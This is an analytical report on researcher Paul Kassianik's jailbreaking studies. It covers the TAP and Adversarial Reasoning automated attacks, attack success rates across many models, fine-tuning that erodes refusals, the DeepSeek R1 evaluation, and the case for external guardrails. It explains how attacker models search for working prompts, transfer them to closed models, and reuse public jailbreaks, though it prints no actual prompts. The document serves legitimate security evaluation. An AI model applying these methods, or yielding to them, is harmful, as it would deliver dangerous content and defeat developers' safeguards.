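# Paul Kassianik on the limits of safety alignment in language models

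## Paul Kassianik's work and the positions he has taken

Paul Kassianik is a researcher at the networking and security company Cisco who works on the security of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models to decline certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. Kassianik and his co-authors have repeatedly broken that training in tests, and since 2023 they have argued that it fails too easily for companies to depend on it. They recommend putting a separate layer of protection around the model, a type of product his employers sell.

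Kassianik studied applied mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley. According to his Cisco biography, he was a research engineer at the software company Salesforce, where he worked on language models that write code and on industrial time series. The biography omits his work at Robust Intelligence, a start-up that sold security products for AI. He was a senior research engineer there in December 2023, when the trade site Techstrong.ai covered his work in *Researchers Use AI in New Automated LLM Jailbreaking Method*. Cisco bought the start-up in October 2024 and describes it as the core of both AI Defense, a security product, and Foundation AI, a group that builds language models for security work. Kassianik has contributed to Foundation AI since 2025. He is first author of its *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025),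 which introduced a model for security analysts.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to continue text, and at that stage it will continue a harmful request about as readily as a harmless one. Later training changes this. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. If they prefer a polite refusal whenever somebody asks how to build a bomb, the model learns to refuse. The work is laborious. For early versions of GPT-4, experts from a variety of fields wrote prompts by hand to expose the model's failures, according to *Tree of Attacks* (2023) by Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues. Developers usually also add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation.

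Kassianik is the third of seven authors on *Tree of Attacks*, which gives a mild example of a refused request. A user asks how to cut down a stop sign, and the model apologises and declines. If someone rewords the question until the model gives relevant instructions, the wording that worked is a jailbreak. Instructions for making a stop sign would not count, because the user asked how to cut one down. *Tree of Attacks* leaves it to the developer's guidelines to determine which answers are undesirable.

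Mehrotra and colleagues use "alignment" to cover a model's training, its system prompt and any filters that block bad outputs. This report uses "safety alignment" only for the training and the system prompt, because Kassianik's argument depends on keeping filters separate from them. Elsewhere in AI safety, "alignment" often refers to the larger question of whether an AI system has goals of its own that conflict with those of its makers, which Kassianik and his co-authors do not address in these texts. They use "unaligned" for models with little or no training to refuse requests, and a jailbroken model in their sense is one that has done what its user wanted.

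### Measuring the failures

Security researchers red-team a system by attacking it to find its failures. People can red-team a language model by hand, trying one wording after another. Kassianik's papers are about automated attacks, in which a program does the searching. *Tree of Attacks* describes TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), a program that uses one language model to reword a request and another to screen the rewordings and score the results.

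The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which the search finds at least one jailbreak. If a program succeeds on 40 requests out of 50, the rate is 80%. Failed attempts before a success don't lower the rate, so it can be high even for a model that nearly always refuses. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and an attacker makes 30 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Real attempts are not independent, because the program learns from its failures, but the example shows why persistence matters so much.

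Mehrotra and colleagues measured success by having GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 10 and counting only a 10 as a jailbreak. They also labelled the answers by hand as a second measure.

Cisco's researchers drew the 50 test requests for *Evaluating Security Risk in DeepSeek and Other Frontier Reasoning Models* (2025) at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests that researchers use to compare attacks and defences. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues published HarmBench in 2024, and its seven categories include cybercrime and misinformation. *Tree of Attacks* came out before HarmBench existed and used a different set of 50 requests.

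Two figures from the same benchmark can measure different things. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) describes putting all 400 requests to Cisco's chat model and reports how often it refused or answered safely. The report calls this a test for "simple toxicity" and includes no automated search for jailbreaks. The refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would fare against TAP.

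An external guardrail is a filter that sits outside the model. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, define guardrails as "the deployed detection and blocking layer that mediates model inputs/outputs". One example is Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta. After the main model drafts an answer, Llama Guard reads the request and the draft together and labels the pair safe or unsafe. If the label is unsafe, the user receives a stock refusal instead of the draft. Installing such a filter does not require retraining the main model. A guardrail is third-party if its supplier is not the model's developer, so Llama Guard is a third-party guardrail when used with OpenAI's GPT-4, but not with Meta's own Llama.

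Kassianik uses "guardrails" more loosely in his earlier texts, to mean anything a developer has done to stop bad answers, including training the model to refuse. So the guardrails he criticised in 2023 are largely different from the ones he recommended.

### What Kassianik and his co-authors argue

Robust Intelligence announced TAP on 5 December 2023, the day it became public, in a post titled *Using AI to Automatically Jailbreak GPT-4 and Other LLMs* (2023). The company wrote that businesses had begun to build applications on language models, and that many relied on the protections that came with them. It said that despite the efforts of OpenAI, Google and Meta, these protections were "not resilient enough to protect enterprises and their users today".

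The best argument for that judgement is in the paper. Most earlier jailbreaking methods took considerable human effort or required access to the model's internals, and many produced gibberish that a filter could spot. TAP runs without supervision, needs only the ability to send the model queries, and produces prompts that read like ordinary language. Mehrotra and colleagues concluded that anyone could use such an attack without understanding language models, and that keeping a model's details secret, a common industry practice, does not prevent it. A company that relies on refusals alone is in effect assuming that nobody will run the program. A laboratory success rate doesn't show how often people do.

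Robust Intelligence also said on the same day that the findings suggested the weakness was "universal across LLM technology", and the company saw no "obvious patches to fundamentally fix" it. If so, switching to a competitor's model will not help, and waiting for the next version may not either. The post also reported that more capable models are easier to break.

The claim that the weakness is "universal" is defensible if it means that every model has some weakness of this kind, but not if it means that all models are about equally weak. The researchers, as quoted in *Researchers Use AI in New Automated LLM Jailbreaking Method*, saw "a very clear difference" between Meta's Llama, which held up well, and the GPT models or Google's PaLM-2. They thought this might be because Llama often refused to follow precise instructions in harmful prompts.

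By early 2025, OpenAI had trained its o1 models to reason at length before answering, partly to improve their refusals, and these models did better than older ones on measures of vulnerability to automated attack. In *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) acknowledged this improvement but asked whether attackers could use extra computation too. They reported that it was possible to bypass guardrails, "even those that leverage increased computation for enhanced safety". A developer who tests a reasoning model only against attacks designed for its predecessors will therefore probably overestimate its safety.

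In Cisco's post of 31 January 2025, after attacking R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese start-up DeepSeek, the researchers wrote of "the urgent need for rigorous security evaluation in AI development". They worried that the methods that made R1 cheap to train might also have weakened its safety, a flaw that mathematics and coding scores would not show. They did not specify who should carry out the evaluation or what a model would have to achieve to pass.

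Kassianik's texts have consistently recommended protection outside the model. In 2023 Robust Intelligence advised companies to take a "model-agnostic approach" that checks a model's inputs and outputs while it is running. The DeepSeek post was more direct about who should supply the protection, urging companies to use "third-party guardrails". This makes sense for a company that runs models from several developers and replaces them often, because each model refuses different things, whereas one filter in front of them applies the same rules to all. A filter can also be updated faster than a model. Swanda and colleagues describe simple pattern-matching rules that Cisco can release against a new attack while it retrains its slower, more general detectors.

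Yet they concede that, to their knowledge, "all current detection systems can be bypassed under some conditions". They compare AI protection to anti-malware software, which reduces risk without guaranteeing immunity. This position is more modest than the 2023 post might lead a customer to expect, but it is also stronger. It means the choice is between two imperfect defences, or both together, and the case for buying a filter depends on how much protection it adds.

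Kassianik and colleagues list "restrictive safety guardrails from commercial providers" among the obstacles that keep security professionals from using the leading models. A defender who wants to analyse an attack may need answers that a cautious model won't give. Weerawardhena and colleagues released their chat model without dedicated safety alignment beyond basic instruction-tuning, and strongly recommended that users add a filter. Together, the texts suggest a view that trained refusals obstruct honest specialists while failing to stop determined attackers, and that control therefore belongs outside the model, though Kassianik has not put it in quite those words.

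### Which of these positions are his own

Kassianik is the sole named author of only one of these argumentative texts, the version of the TAP post that Cisco republished on its own blog after the acquisition. It includes the positions on weak guardrails, universality and model-agnostic checks. There is also contemporary evidence that he wrote the original, since *Researchers Use AI in New Automated LLM Jailbreaking Method* attributes the post's executive summary to him by name. But Help Net Security's *Researchers automated jailbreaking of LLMs with other LLMs* credits the same words to "Robust Intelligence researchers".

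Even so, the post is a company document. It uses the phrase "our research" throughout, and its wording changed when Cisco became the owner. Robust Intelligence's version named OpenAI, Google and Meta, while Cisco's refers to "the model creators". The original ended by inviting readers to learn about the start-up's AI Firewall, and the new version promotes Cisco AI Defense.

Everything else is joint work. The DeepSeek post appears on Kassianik's author page but credits six researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania. *Adversarial Reasoning* lists him as one of two contacts for correspondence. Its first author, Mahdi Sabbaghi, was an intern at Robust Intelligence during most of the work.

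| Date | Text | Named authors | Kassianik's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | TAP paper, Mehrotra and colleagues | 7 | third |
| December 2023, republished later | TAP post, Cisco version | 1 | sole author |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 post, Cisco | 6 | third |
| February 2025 | Adversarial Reasoning paper, Sabbaghi and colleagues | 6 | second |
| April 2025 | Security model report, Kassianik and colleagues | 18 | first |
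| August 2025 | Chat model report, Weerawardhena and colleagues | 17 | second |
| September 2025 | Guardrail platform paper, Swanda and colleagues | 6 | fifth |

His author page at Cisco also lists a February 2026 post about a security model that writes summaries for users of Splunk, a Cisco product for monitoring computer systems.

Kassianik probably also favours red-teaming by outsiders who are independent of the developer. This is an inference from his practice, since he has helped to attack models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek while working for none of them. He does not call for outside red-teaming in any of the texts above, and no talk, interview or personal post in which he does has come to light. The nearest explicit statement is from Yaron Singer, then chief executive of Robust Intelligence, who told Techstrong.ai in 2023 that companies should "independently assess the risks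 of any model before use" through red-teaming.

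## Whether safety training can withstand automated attack

Getting past a model's refusals may take skill and patience, or it may be so easy that almost anyone could do it. Robust Intelligence's advice to companies in 2023 depended mostly on refusals being easy to break, since few businesses would buy a security product to stop an attack that takes an expert a month. Attack success rates obscure this difference because they ignore failed attempts.

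### What TAP achieved

Mehrotra and colleagues ran the attack against nine models for the final version of their TAP paper, published in 2024. They used 50 requests for harmful information and counted the queries the program sent to the target model for each one.

| Model | Jailbroken, GPT-4 judging | Jailbroken, researchers judging | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 84% | 11.8 |
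| PaLM-2 | 98% | 70% | 16.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 76% | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 88% | 16.2 |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 74% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 76% | 22.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 80% | 23.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 42% | 116.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 4% | 66.4 |

The attack needed fewer than 30 queries on average against seven of the nine models. The best earlier attack of this type had succeeded against GPT-4 on 60% of the requests.

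The headline figures are somewhat too high. GPT-4, acting as judge, counted 13% of failed attempts as jailbreaks. When Mehrotra and colleagues labelled the answers themselves, without knowing which attack had produced each one, the success rate fell for seven models, and for PaLM-2 it fell by 28 points. They also cut every answer off at 150 tokens, or roughly 110 words, so the rates measure how often a model began to comply, not how often a criminal would have got something useful.

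Even so, TAP's success on three-quarters of the 50 requests is a very poor result for GPT-4. The researchers generated another 123 requests after they had finished designing the attack, and TAP succeeded on 89% of them against GPT-4 and 6% against Llama-2-7B. The new requests were variants of the old ones, so this is better evidence that the attack wasn't overfitted to the original 50 than that it works for other kinds of harm.

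For most of these models, then, TAP supports the stronger claim that they could be broken with few queries. But the query counts leave out calls to the judge, which was GPT-4, one of the best models of the day. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, TAP's success rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 4%, because the weaker judge kept marking attempts as successful too early. Robust Intelligence's finding that "small unaligned LLMs" can jailbreak the latest models was true of the model that wrote the prompts, but the attack also needed a much larger model as the judge. That requirement is less of an obstacle now that models as good as the original GPT-4 are free to download.

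### Was the weakness universal, and did capability make it worse?

Llama-2-7B is the obvious problem for the claim that the weakness was "universal", because TAP broke it on only two of 50 requests. The researchers also tried 136 prompts that had worked on Vicuna, GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo on other models. None worked on Llama-2-7B, and 15 worked on Claude 3 Opus.

But an older attack, which needs access to a model's internals, had already broken Llama-2-7B on 54% of the same requests, using about 256,000 queries for each. So an attacker could break Llama-2-7B in 2023, but only with far more queries than TAP's other targets required. The universality claim is therefore true if it means that any model can be broken, but not if it means that a few queries are always enough.

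The December 2023 version of the paper, like the company's post, concluded that "More capable LLMs are easier to break". Mehrotra and colleagues based this on the gap between Llama and the GPT and PaLM models, but they attributed the gap to Llama's refusal habits, an explanation that doesn't involve capability. The result for Vicuna also counts against the conclusion, since the attack had a 98% success rate on this model, which was small and weak compared with GPT-4 and had little safety training. Success rates on the GPT models rise roughly with capability when GPT-4 is the judge, but by the researchers' own labels the attack succeeded more often on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on GPT-4. The main text of the 2024 version no longer includes the conclusion.

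The idea has some merit, though, because a model can't comply with a disguised request that it doesn't understand. Cisco's *Fine-Tuning LLMs Breaks Their Safety and Security Alignment* describes a test in which the researchers had to discard the encoded queries because Llama-2-7B could not read them well enough to respond. A better model would have understood more of them, and its safety training would have had to cover those too.

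Newer data suggest that this effect is real but easily outweighed. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports Cisco's tests of 15 commercial models with attacks spread over several turns of conversation. Against GPT-5.4, 24.68% of the attacks succeeded, about twice the rate for its smaller siblings Mini (12.18%) and Nano (12.61%). Among Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, the largest, Opus, had the lowest rate (11.16%) and the smallest, Haiku, had the highest (13.53%), but with fewer than 500 attacks per model, those two figures are too close to rank. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker credits improvements in safeguards primarily to effort and investment, not to model capability. That explanation fits the pattern better than the 2023 slogan does, and a model's resistance to attack seems to depend mainly on how much effort its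 developer has put into protecting it.

### A stronger attacker

Llama-2-7B resisted attacks less well in a later experiment. In February 2025, Sabbaghi and colleagues introduced Adversarial Reasoning, a program that estimates how close a model is to complying and uses the estimate to improve its next attack. It got Llama-2-7B to comply with 60% of 50 requests. TAP reached 48% in the same experiment, twelve times its rate in the earlier paper.

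The two papers used different requests and different judges, so the 4% and 48% figures are not directly comparable. Much of the rise probably came from the change in attacking model. Sabbaghi and colleagues had replaced Vicuna with the stronger Mixtral, and they measured the effect on another target, Llama-3-8B. TAP broke it on 18% of requests when Vicuna wrote the prompts and on 76% when Mixtral did. A developer who had tested Llama-3-8B only with Vicuna would have thought it fairly safe.

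A low attack success rate is evidence of robustness only against attacks like those tested. For example, the model R2D2 was trained to withstand attacks that add strings of gibberish to a request, and one such attack had a 0% success rate against it. TAP and Adversarial Reasoning, which use ordinary sentences, both had a 100% success rate.

Some safety training did help. Adversarial Reasoning broke the standard Llama-3-8B on 88% of requests, but broke a version with stronger safety training on only 44%. It succeeded on 2% of requests against Cygnet, which is related to that version and has a strict safety filter.

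The program needs to read a target's internal probabilities, which companies such as OpenAI don't expose. For closed models, the researchers therefore ran the search on open models and reused the resulting prompts. This worked on 56% of requests to OpenAI's o1-preview, 36% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and all of those to DeepSeek's model. The researchers checked each jailbreak by hand, so false positives are less of a concern than with TAP.

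The attack took more attempts, however. When the researchers sent o1-preview only the most promising prompt for each request, at most 14% succeeded. The 56% came from trying all the prompts that the search had collected. The result is good evidence that o1-preview could be broken, but weaker evidence that breaking it was easy. A few hundred queries cost little, and the researchers published their code, but each failed query gives the developer a chance to notice the attack.

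### Whether reasoning protects a model

OpenAI trained o1 to refuse better using what it calls deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. According to Sabbaghi and colleagues, the training uses adversarial examples and material written by people.

In *Paradigms and Robustness*, a 2024 talk given while he worked at OpenAI, Alex Wei explained why letting a model reason before it answers might address the cause of jailbreaks and not just the latest examples. An ordinary chatbot has learned several objectives, such as continuing text plausibly, following instructions and staying safe, and an attacker can set them against each other. Its safety training also covers far less than the text from which it first learned, so an unusual request may fall outside what it has learned to refuse. A model that answers immediately must interpret the request,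 follow it and judge its safety all at once. If it reasons first, it can check its planned response before giving it. The o1 models did better than GPT-4o on OpenAI's jailbreak tests, but Wei conceded that they were far from perfect and that more reasoning won't settle cases where the developer's policy is ambiguous.

The experiments by Sabbaghi and colleagues support their reply that attackers can use reasoning too, but they also provide some of the better evidence for Wei. TAP broke GPT-4o on 88% of requests and o1-preview, a reasoning model, on only 20%. Adversarial Reasoning broke o1-preview on 56%, while the same version of the attack broke GPT-4o on 86%. The improved attack therefore removed much, but not all, of the reasoning model's advantage.

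The comparison between GPT-4o and o1-preview is imperfect because the models differ in more than whether they reason. Cisco's 2026 tests come closer to isolating the effect of reasoning. Conley and Chang ran xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off and then on, and the success rate of multi-turn attacks fell from 88.30% to 43.47%, a large drop that still left the model vulnerable. Models can also become more resistant without reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not reason before answering, held up better than o1-preview against Adversarial Reasoning.

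In the long run, the outcome depends on whether extra computation helps the defender more than the attacker. Neither paper measures this directly. A proper test would set a compute budget for each side, raise both together and measure whether attacks succeed more or less often.

### Fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune a model, training it further on their own material, and this can also undo its safety training. Cisco's post on the subject describes research from May 2024 on Llama-2-7B, the model that had resisted TAP so well. The testers gave 250 queries from an existing collection of jailbreaks to the original model and to three versions that Microsoft researchers had adapted for biomedicine, finance and law. People scored each answer for harmfulness from 0 to 4. The original scored above 1 on 1.6% of the queries, and the adapted versions did so on 26.4% to 27.6%.

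Cisco summarises this as the adapted models being "over 22 times more likely" to respond harmfully, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The probability of a harmful response rose about seventeenfold.

Nobody intended to weaken these models, and the new training material was not harmful. The post's tentative explanation is that safety training makes harmful answers less probable without removing them, so later changes to the model can make them probable again. If so, refusals are a fragile safeguard even for a company that faces no determined attackers. The queries came from a fixed list of known jailbreaks, so the finding is about attacks that take little effort. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks worked that the original model had mostly resisted.

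Cisco's result comes from three models adapted by one method, which is narrow evidence for a general claim, but later work is consistent with it. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) treats the loss of safety as a known vulnerability, and adds that seemingly trivial changes in the fine-tuning set-up produced surprisingly different safety scores. Cisco's finding that fine-tuning reduces safety is therefore more trustworthy than its measurement of how much.

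Kassianik does not appear to have been an author. The post names only Blaine Nelson, who had worked with him on TAP. Its conclusion, that companies need an independent safety layer that fine-tuning can't affect, is very close to Kassianik's own.

### How much effort a jailbreak takes now

The models in Kassianik's papers are old, and their successors are better at refusing harmful requests. The clearest measurements of the change come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested more than 30 leading systems. Its staff look for universal jailbreaks, techniques that work across a range of harmful requests. These are harder to find than a separate prompt for each request, which is what TAP looks for. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. An expert took about 40 times as long to break the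 newer one. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes an increase from minutes to several hours.

The fortyfold increase is real progress, but it is narrower than the number suggests. The UK AI Security Institute measured it on requests related to biological misuse, where developers have particular reason to invest, and reports rising effort only for certain models and kinds of request. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks* says some providers' latest models take about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. The institute also tests whatever safeguards a company uses, so the increase can't be attributed to trained refusals alone. Although its staff found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested, the institute's data show that the best-defended systems are no longer easy to break, at least for the most dangerous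 requests.

Cisco's May 2026 report covers more ordinary failures. Conley and Chang sent each of the 15 models 2,006 single prompts and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. Their rates are the share of individual attacks that succeeded, so they can't be compared with TAP's, which are based on whether any attempt at a request works. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, avoids comparing published rates for multi-turn attacks because studies differ in their requests, judges, turn limits and stopping rules.

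In Cisco's own tests, multi-turn attacks succeeded 7.89% of the time against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, 73.35% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and even more often against Grok 4.1 Fast when it wasn't reasoning. Those last two models were still easy to break in 2026. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 2.19% of single prompts and 11.16% of multi-turn attacks succeeded. Models defend against some requests much better than others, but a model that fails 11% of the time offers little protection against someone who can keep trying.

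The single-prompt failures were most common for hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, which helps to reconcile Cisco's findings with the institute's. Developers have made it much harder to get answers to the most dangerous requests, but many less dangerous ones still get through fairly easily, and these may worry a bank or retailer with a public chatbot more. Cisco also tested the models without the system prompts and filters that a finished product would have, so the results are a poor estimate of how often real products fail, though they are a good test of trained refusals.

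Cisco concluded that multi-turn attack "remains an open challenge across the frontier", as quoted by the trade site DIGIT. An earlier Cisco study of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, found success rates from 25.86% to more than 92%, according to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*. The new conclusion is a more careful version of the 2023 claim that the weakness was universal, and it is supported by better evidence.

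A defence that takes experts hours to break is also less secure than it sounds, because somebody may automate the work. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such a program may take great skill to develop but need not take much to run, so a defence that is hard to break today can become easy to break once someone shares the tool.

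## Outside testing and the DeepSeek R1 evaluation

Developers test their models before release, but they choose which tests to run and which scores to publish. When the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it advertised the model's coding ability but published no benchmark results for its safeguards, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a US government body that tests AI models.

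The scores developers publish can make their models look better than they are. By DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) committed to a set of tests in advance, including some private ones, and found V4 Pro as capable as a model released eight months earlier. These tests measured ability, but developers are just as free to choose their own safety tests.

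V4 Pro also provides the best argument for letting outsiders attack a model. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) of FAR.AI put harmful requests to it directly, and it refused all of them. A developer that tested only direct requests could therefore have accurately reported a perfect refusal rate. The researchers then tried three attacks, which succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every area tested, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. The quickest took about 15 minutes and reused a jailbreak already posted online for an earlier DeepSeek model.

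Kassianik's main contribution to this case is the test of DeepSeek R1 that he and five colleagues from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published on 31 January 2025.

### The test of R1

R1 was less than two weeks old and had alarmed investors because it rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of about $6 million. Most discussion had focused on its performance. Cisco's researchers ran an automated attack on R1 and five other models, using their 50 HarmBench requests. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, to 0 so that the same prompt should get the same answer each time. Software detected refusals, and people checked the jailbreaks.

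The assessment cost less than $50, presumably not counting the researchers' time. That low cost is its most persuasive argument for outside testing. Anyone can download R1, so a university or a small regulator could have done the same work without DeepSeek's permission.

SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* lists the six models, including two that reason before answering, R1 and o1-preview. The table gives the results for five of the six, with the range of true rates statistically compatible with each score. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored between the highest and the lowest.

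| Model | Attack success rate | Requests out of 50 | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 50 | 93% to 100% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 96% | 48 | 86% to 99.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 43 | 73% to 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 18 | 23% to 51% |
| o1-preview | 26% | 13 | 15% to 40% |

### How far DeepSeek stood apart

Cisco wrote that R1's result "contrasts starkly with other leading models". That is true of o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not of Llama.

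Fifty requests are enough to show that R1 was very easy to break. If the attack worked on only 93% of all such requests, it would score 50 out of 50 about one time in 38. But 50 requests are too few to separate R1 from Llama. If all the models faced the same requests, these two differed on only two of them, where the attack worked on R1 but not on Llama. If the models were equally weak, each difference would be equally likely to favor either one, so both would favor the same model half the time (p = 0.5), and the result is no evidence that R1 was weaker than Llama.

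GPT-4o resisted on seven requests where R1 did not. If the two models were equally vulnerable, seven differences would all favor the same model about once in 64 times (p ≈ 0.016), so this is fair evidence that R1 was weaker than GPT-4o. The evidence is slightly weaker than the p-value implies because R1 was compared with five models, and each comparison was another chance for a difference this large to arise by luck.

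A larger sample would have helped. If the four-point gap to Llama had held over 150 requests, it would have been a difference of six requests (p ≈ 0.03), and the extra 100 requests would have cost less than $100 at Cisco's prices. The post also omits query counts, which would have been useful.

A fairer headline would have been that three of the six models, including DeepSeek's, were very easy to break. Some press coverage came close to this. Tangermann, in *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found*, wrote that Llama "flunked almost as badly", and CX Today's *Cisco Researchers Shred DeepSeek, Blast Its Safety and Security* made the same point about Llama and GPT-4o. But Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, compared R1 only with o1-preview. The test used a program to search for wordings that worked, but Dyos described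 it as 50 "common" jailbreak prompts, which makes it sound as if the testers had used a list of old tricks.

Readers who commented under Cisco's post were often more sceptical than the journalists. One pointed out that Llama and GPT-4o "don't fare much better". Others accused Cisco of undermining a competitor to American companies, or argued that an open research model needs no refusals because whoever builds a product with it can add their own. That last objection has some force against the test's importance, but it gives no reason to doubt the numbers.

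### Two scores for o1-preview

The Adversarial Reasoning paper came out three days after the post. Its rate for o1-preview, 56%, is more than twice the post's, but its rates for R1, Llama, GPT-4o and Claude are identical to those in the table above. The two texts therefore almost certainly describe the same experiment.

The researchers did not explain the change in either text, but the paper contains some clues. Prompts that Sabbaghi and colleagues developed against a single open model broke o1-preview on at most 30% of requests, and they reached 56% by using three open models together. The 26% figure is about what an earlier or smaller run would produce.

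Chance may also have contributed. OpenAI did not let the researchers set o1-preview's temperature to 0, so Cisco's statement that it tested the models at that setting can't be true of this model. The model's content filter also sometimes blocked a prompt on one attempt and let it through on another. For the paper, the researchers repeated a blocked query three times before accepting the refusal, and a different rule would change the score.

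The discrepancy matters because o1 was Cisco's example of a well-defended model that "blocks a majority of adversarial attacks". The attack succeeded on 56% of the requests, even though most individual attempts still failed. R1 was still clearly weaker, failing on 22 more of the 50 requests, but the gap between the two models had shrunk from 74 percentage points to 44.

The o1 and Gemini models came with content filters, while the researchers ran Llama-3.1-405B without Llama Guard, so some of the difference between the models may come from filters rather than trained refusals.

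### Whether cheap training was to blame

Cisco said three cost-saving methods "may have compromised" R1's safety: reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results; chain-of-thought self-evaluation, in which the model checks its own reasoning; and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger model's output.

The test could not show that the cheaper training methods Cisco had in mind made R1 easier to attack, because it compared finished models from different companies, which also differ in their data, size and safety training. DeepSeek may have put little effort into refusals, as one commenter suggested. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train the same model with and without the cheaper methods, give both versions the same safety training, and attack each.

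Cisco's results also fit its suggestion badly. OpenAI used reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought reasoning for o1 too, and o1-preview did best. Llama's developer had a far larger budget than DeepSeek's reported $6 million, but Llama did about as badly as R1. Cisco described distillation as the way DeepSeek made smaller models from the large one, so it can't have weakened the large one. The peer-reviewed version of the Adversarial Reasoning paper repeats the 100% result and the conclusion that R1 lacks robust guardrails, but makes no claim about training costs.

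*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence by comparing two R1 models with their closest non-reasoning relatives. It compares R1-70b with Llama 3.3, which was trained further on R1's output to produce R1-70b, and the full R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Higher numbers are better in the first three rows and worse in the last.

| Test | Llama 3.3 | R1-70b | DeepSeek-V3 | R1 | OpenAI o3-mini |
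|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, general policy | 52.9% | 46.0% | 38.8% | 51.6% | 70.1% |
| Safe answers, cyberattacks | 27.1% | 22.3% | 14.6% | 7.4% | 80.9% |
| Safe answers, running code | 70.4% | 43.2% | 82.2% | 49.6% | 95.4% |
| Jailbreak success rate | 82.1% | 74.6% | 84.6% | 73.9% | 56.6% |

Distillation seems to have made Llama 3.3 less safe against undisguised harmful requests, much as ordinary fine-tuning does, so Cisco's suggestion has some support for the smaller models. But R1-70b was slightly harder to jailbreak than the original Llama, and the full R1 was safer than DeepSeek-V3 on two tests and less safe on the other two. Zhou and colleagues thought that R1 had probably received too little safety training. That is the simpler explanation, and o3-mini's scores show that a reasoning model can do much better.

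### What other testers found

Zhou and colleagues also found that R1 had the lowest jailbreak rate of the four open models, which is hard to reconcile with a headline that singles it out. They used a fixed set of 810 prompts, whereas Cisco's program kept searching until it found a prompt that worked. R1's reasoning sometimes flagged a prompt as dangerous, which may protect the model better against a single attempt than against a persistent search.

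Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Illusory Safety*, tried about a dozen jailbreaks on R1 and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They judged R1 "somewhat less robust" overall, though the gap varied a lot between jailbreaks. They also fine-tuned four models, including a smaller R1 and GPT-4o, to remove their refusals, and all four then scored above 80% for harmfulness.

By September 2025 the gap was much clearer. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a newer version of R1 answered 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. But the American models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which were newer than any model in Cisco's test. DeepSeek was well behind the best American developers on this measure by then, but that doesn't show that it differed much from Llama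 in January.

Not all Chinese or open-weight models share this weakness. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. This suggests that a developer's choices matter more than the country it is based in. However, GLM-5.2 did worse on sensitive biology questions, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals altogether.

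### What makes a test independent

Independent testers may lack the access they need to test a model properly. Cisco's researchers had good access to R1 because its files are public, but they couldn't control o1-preview's temperature or filter. American companies have given CAISI more help. For its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI measured the abilities of OpenAI and Anthropic models with their filters off, then tested safeguards with the filters on. It ran the Chinese models from downloaded files, without any filters the developers' own services might add, and warned that tests of those services could give different results. However, a missing filter is unlikely to explain DeepSeek's poor results, since FAR.AI bypassed V4 Pro's safeguards through DeepSeek's official service.

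Other people must also be able to check the work. Cisco's post described the sample and the settings but did not name the algorithm, list the 50 requests or state how many attempts each one took. The paper and its code supplied much of this information, and without them nobody could have traced the discrepancy over o1-preview. FAR.AI's post on V4 Pro is harder to check because it omits the number of requests behind its percentages.

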